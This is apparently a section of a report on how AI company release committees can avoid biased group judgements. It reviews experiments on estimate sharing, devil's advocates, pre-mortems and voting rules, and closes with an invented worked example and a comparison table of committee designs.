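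Sharing numerical estimates also seems to help groups whose members are politically like-minded. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) asked Democrats and Republicans to estimate politically charged facts, then let them revise their answers after seeing estimates from their own party. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, this made people more accurate and brought the two parties' beliefs closer together.

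This result is compatible with the Colorado experiment, in which like-minded groups moved further apart, because the tasks differed. The Colorado groups exchanged arguments about policy, while Becker's participants exchanged numerical estimates on factual questions, so they had no one-sided set of arguments to absorb. Becker stresses that his participants were motivated to be accurate and that people who want to stir up controversy might behave differently. A reviewer who wants a launch to go ahead may fall somewhere between the two.

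One explanation for the improvement is that people who know more revise their answers less. Suppose three unsure reviewers estimate a risk at 2 per cent and a well-informed colleague estimates it at 8, so the average is 3.5. If the unsure reviewers move halfway to that average and the colleague doesn't move, the average rises to about 4.1, closer to the colleague's figure. If the colleague is stubborn but wrong, the same process makes the group less accurate.

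Other work shows that exchanging estimates isn't always safe. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Whether social influence helped depended on how widely people's first estimates varied and how much a few people dominated the exchange. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated agents whose only goal was accuracy. The agents still polarized, partly because of how they judged which sources to trust. Reviewers might also polarize if they give more weight to colleagues who agree with them.

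It also matters whether members share probabilities or yes-or-no answers. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people in politically mixed online networks judged whether news stories were true. Exchanging probabilities improved their judgements more than exchanging yes-or-no answers did. If the limit for release were a 10 per cent risk, a reviewer who estimated 9 per cent and one who estimated 1 per cent would both vote for release, so a show of hands would hide the difference between them.

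### Assigned critics and real dissenters

If nobody on a committee objects to a release, the chair can ask someone to play devil's advocate, which seems to be better than having no critic. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk, reviewing this research in 1990, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with what appeared to be three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. The participant and two of the others favoured low compensation. In some sessions the third argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked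 for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both cases.

In an experiment reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), a sincere dissenter led to better results than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to agree with the assigned position. The experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. According to a summary in the paper, people who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. An assigned critic could therefore increase drift by giving members practice at defending what they already believe.

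That last comparison suggests that a company shouldn't make its most worried reviewer the official critic, because colleagues may start to treat that person's sincere objections as part of the job. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, but that they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

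Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible because Schwenk compared having an assigned critic with having none, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a real dissenter. Their measures also differed, and more or better ideas don't guarantee a better decision. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) did measure decisions, and found that teams with a devil's advocate chose better than teams in free discussion. But the teams with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

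Someone who really disagrees can help a group even when they are wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7 per cent |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 26 per cent |
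| Disagreed, and somebody preferred the best candidate | 62 per cent |
| All members had full information | 100 per cent |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up more of the facts. One group that agreed mentioned no facts and stopped once its members found that their preferences matched. These results are a reason to use the disagreement a committee already has before creating any artificially. For example, if members' private estimates range from 2 to 18 per cent, the chair doesn't need to assign a critic.

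### Imagining failure and repeating the review

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the pre-mortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has already failed and lists possible reasons. This makes it easier to raise a worry without seeming disloyal, because everyone has been told to find one. A release committee might imagine that attackers got past the safeguards within a month, and ask how they did it.

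Businesses have used pre-mortems for years, but Nicholson and colleagues knew of no earlier experimental test. In a similar exercise they created, groups imagined that their hiring decision had gone badly wrong, thought of reasons and considered what to change. Across two studies using a hidden-profile task, the exercise helped groups share information and make better decisions. This is promising, but hiring has little in common with judging the risk of a rare catastrophe.

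In a pre-mortem about release, members look only for reasons to worry, so the exercise could replace a drift towards complacency with a drift towards alarm. The committee could balance it by also imagining that it had delayed the model for three months and learnt nothing. Members should record an estimate before either exercise, so that they can see whether a vivid story changed their estimates more than new facts did.

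A company could also have two groups review the same file separately before they compare conclusions. If it puts the safety team in one group and the product team in the other, each may drift in its own direction. Assigning people at random is more informative. If one group then estimates 4 per cent and the other 12, the difference is probably due partly to chance in who was in each group and what they discussed, and executives should trust neither figure very much.

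Agreement between the groups is harder to interpret. Suppose each of the two groups has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a flaw. If they notice flaws independently, at least one will notice it 84 per cent of the time. That gain shrinks if both start from the same misleading summary.

### Voting rules and the default

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, set out options for a board that promotes ethical behaviour at an AI company. They warn that the board may be unable to act if a decision needs too many votes. Inaction delays a model's release if the board must approve it first, but allows the release if it goes ahead unless the board stops it.

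Suppose seven members each have a 70 per cent chance of judging a model correctly, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often the committee makes each kind of mistake under different rules.

| Votes needed to depart from the default | Default is delay: releases an unsafe model | Default is delay: holds back a safe one | Default is release: releases an unsafe model | Default is release: holds back a safe one |
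|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 (majority) | 13 per cent | 13 per cent | 13 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 5 of 7 (supermajority) | 3 per cent | 35 per cent | 35 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 7 of 7 (unanimity) | 0.02 per cent | 92 per cent | 92 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

Requiring a supermajority of five votes makes a committee more cautious if the votes are needed to approve a release, but makes unsafe releases more likely if they are needed to stop one. A company that thinks releasing an unsafe model is much worse than delaying a safe one might require five votes to approve, and accept that it will hold back about a third of its safe models for more testing.

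Real committee members often make the same mistakes, so a like-minded committee will agree far more often than the table implies, whether it is right or wrong. A unanimity rule gives a lone doubter a veto but also makes that person the only obstacle to everyone else's plans. In the Karlsruhe experiment, which used real money, unanimity and median voting produced similar results, though the students had much less reason to pressure one another than committee members do.

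Counting only the members present can lower the number of votes needed for a decision. On a ten-member board, a majority of all members is six votes, but if only seven attend, a majority of those present is four. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, uses a majority of members present. For a release decision, the company could let absent members submit an estimate in writing, or require a minimum number of votes regardless of attendance.

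Written dissents don't change the result of a vote, but they can stop it from looking more certain than it was. A useful dissent would name the evidence its author thinks the majority misread and the test result that would change the author's mind. No experiment described here tested written dissents by themselves. Members might become less willing to change their minds after signing a dissent, so it makes sense to write dissents after the last round of discussion.

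### Proposals for AI companies

Schuett and colleagues argue that an ethics board's influence depends partly on its practical rules. For example, a board that can meet only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency. They also point out that other teams may check risks less carefully if they expect the board to do so, which could make the company's risk review worse overall.

The boards they describe had bigger problems than their voting rules. Google shut down an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about two of its members. Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, so better discussion within the board wouldn't have helped. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned after the announcement.

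Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a different check, in which internal auditors independent of senior management report to the board of directors. They would examine how well the company decides whether a model is safe, without making that decision themselves, and staff could bring concerns to them. Researchers have linked internal audit in other industries to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow things down, that senior management can capture them, and that the benefits depend on having people who can spot a bad process.

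In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, which includes safety committees, release gates and the power to override decisions. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, and say the findings from these audits stay valid longest. They also link their proposal to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that they manage systemic risks adequately. The code doesn't require internal auditors to provide that assurance.

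An auditor could check whether reviewers submitted estimates before the meeting, whether the chair passed on every piece of evidence and whether a dissent reached the directors. Interviews with staff, which Gomez and colleagues list as a possible source for auditors, could also reveal facts that never came up. But Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit could miss a faulty procedure until the company had used it three times.

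Neither audit proposal would have companies measure how discussion changes reviewers' estimates. Adding this to a governance audit would be fairly easy if the committee already kept sealed estimates, but nearly impossible otherwise.

### One release, judged twice

In this invented example, seven people review a model, and the company's limit is a 10 per cent chance of severe harm. Before they meet, they would privately estimate the chance at 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 14 and 18 per cent, with a median of 6. The lowest estimate is that of the executive who leads the meeting. Everyone knows that the filter did well in standard tests. One member also knows that it weakens in long conversations, another that the outside testers had two days instead of ten, and a third that a similar safeguard failed last year.

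In the first version, the executive opens by calling the safeguards strong and suggesting 3 per cent. Two colleagues agree. The member at 14 per cent says "perhaps 8". The member at 18 per cent mentions long conversations, but somebody replies that few users talk to the model for that long. Nobody brings up the shortened outside test or last year's failure. The group settles on 4 per cent and releases the model.

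In the second version, each of the seven members submits a sealed estimate with their evidence. Someone from outside the product team compiles the evidence without names or figures, and the committee discusses each item, with the executive speaking last. Members then see the anonymous first estimates and submit new ones: 5, 6, 8, 11, 12, 14 and 18 per cent. The median is now 11 per cent, which is above the limit.

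Four members' estimates are over the limit and three are under it. If release needs a majority, the company holds the model back. If release is the default and stopping it takes five votes, the company releases the model despite the higher estimate, so the better discussion does not affect the decision.

Suppose the company holds it back. The member at 5 per cent writes a dissent, arguing that the problem with long conversations affected an older version of the filter and asking for a new test of the current one. The directors receive the dissent with the decision. If the new test goes well, the committee can reconsider within days.

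The estimate drifted 5 points in the second version, compared with 2 in the first. But members moved in the second version because they had learnt three relevant facts, whereas in the first version they moved mainly because of who spoke first. If the private facts had been reassuring, the same procedure would have lowered the estimate.

### Comparing the designs

The evidence ratings below refer to how well each design is likely to work in an AI safety committee, which none of the experiments studied.

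| Design | Drift it targets | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed estimates, with evidence discussed before opinions | Either direction | Moderate, mostly from students | Preparation before each meeting |
| Delphi rounds | Either direction | Moderate, mostly on questions with known answers | Several days and less open debate |
| Leader speaks last | Towards the leader's view | Indirect | Very little |
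| Assigned critic | Towards the majority's view | Mixed: better than no critic, weaker than a real dissenter | Personal conflict, and members may dig in |
| Pre-mortem | Complacent | Weak but promising | Possible alarmed drift |
| Separate parallel groups | Whatever is peculiar to one group | Indirect | Twice the reviewers and more risk of leaks |
| Secret ballot | Towards the majority's view | Indirect | Doubters may not explain themselves |
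| Supermajority or unanimity | Away from the default | Mainly arithmetic | More mistakes in favour of the default |
| Written dissent | Either direction, by exposing it to directors | Untested by itself | Time, and positions may harden |
| Internal audit | None directly; it checks whether the other rules work | Evidence from other industries only | Delay, and more access to secrets |
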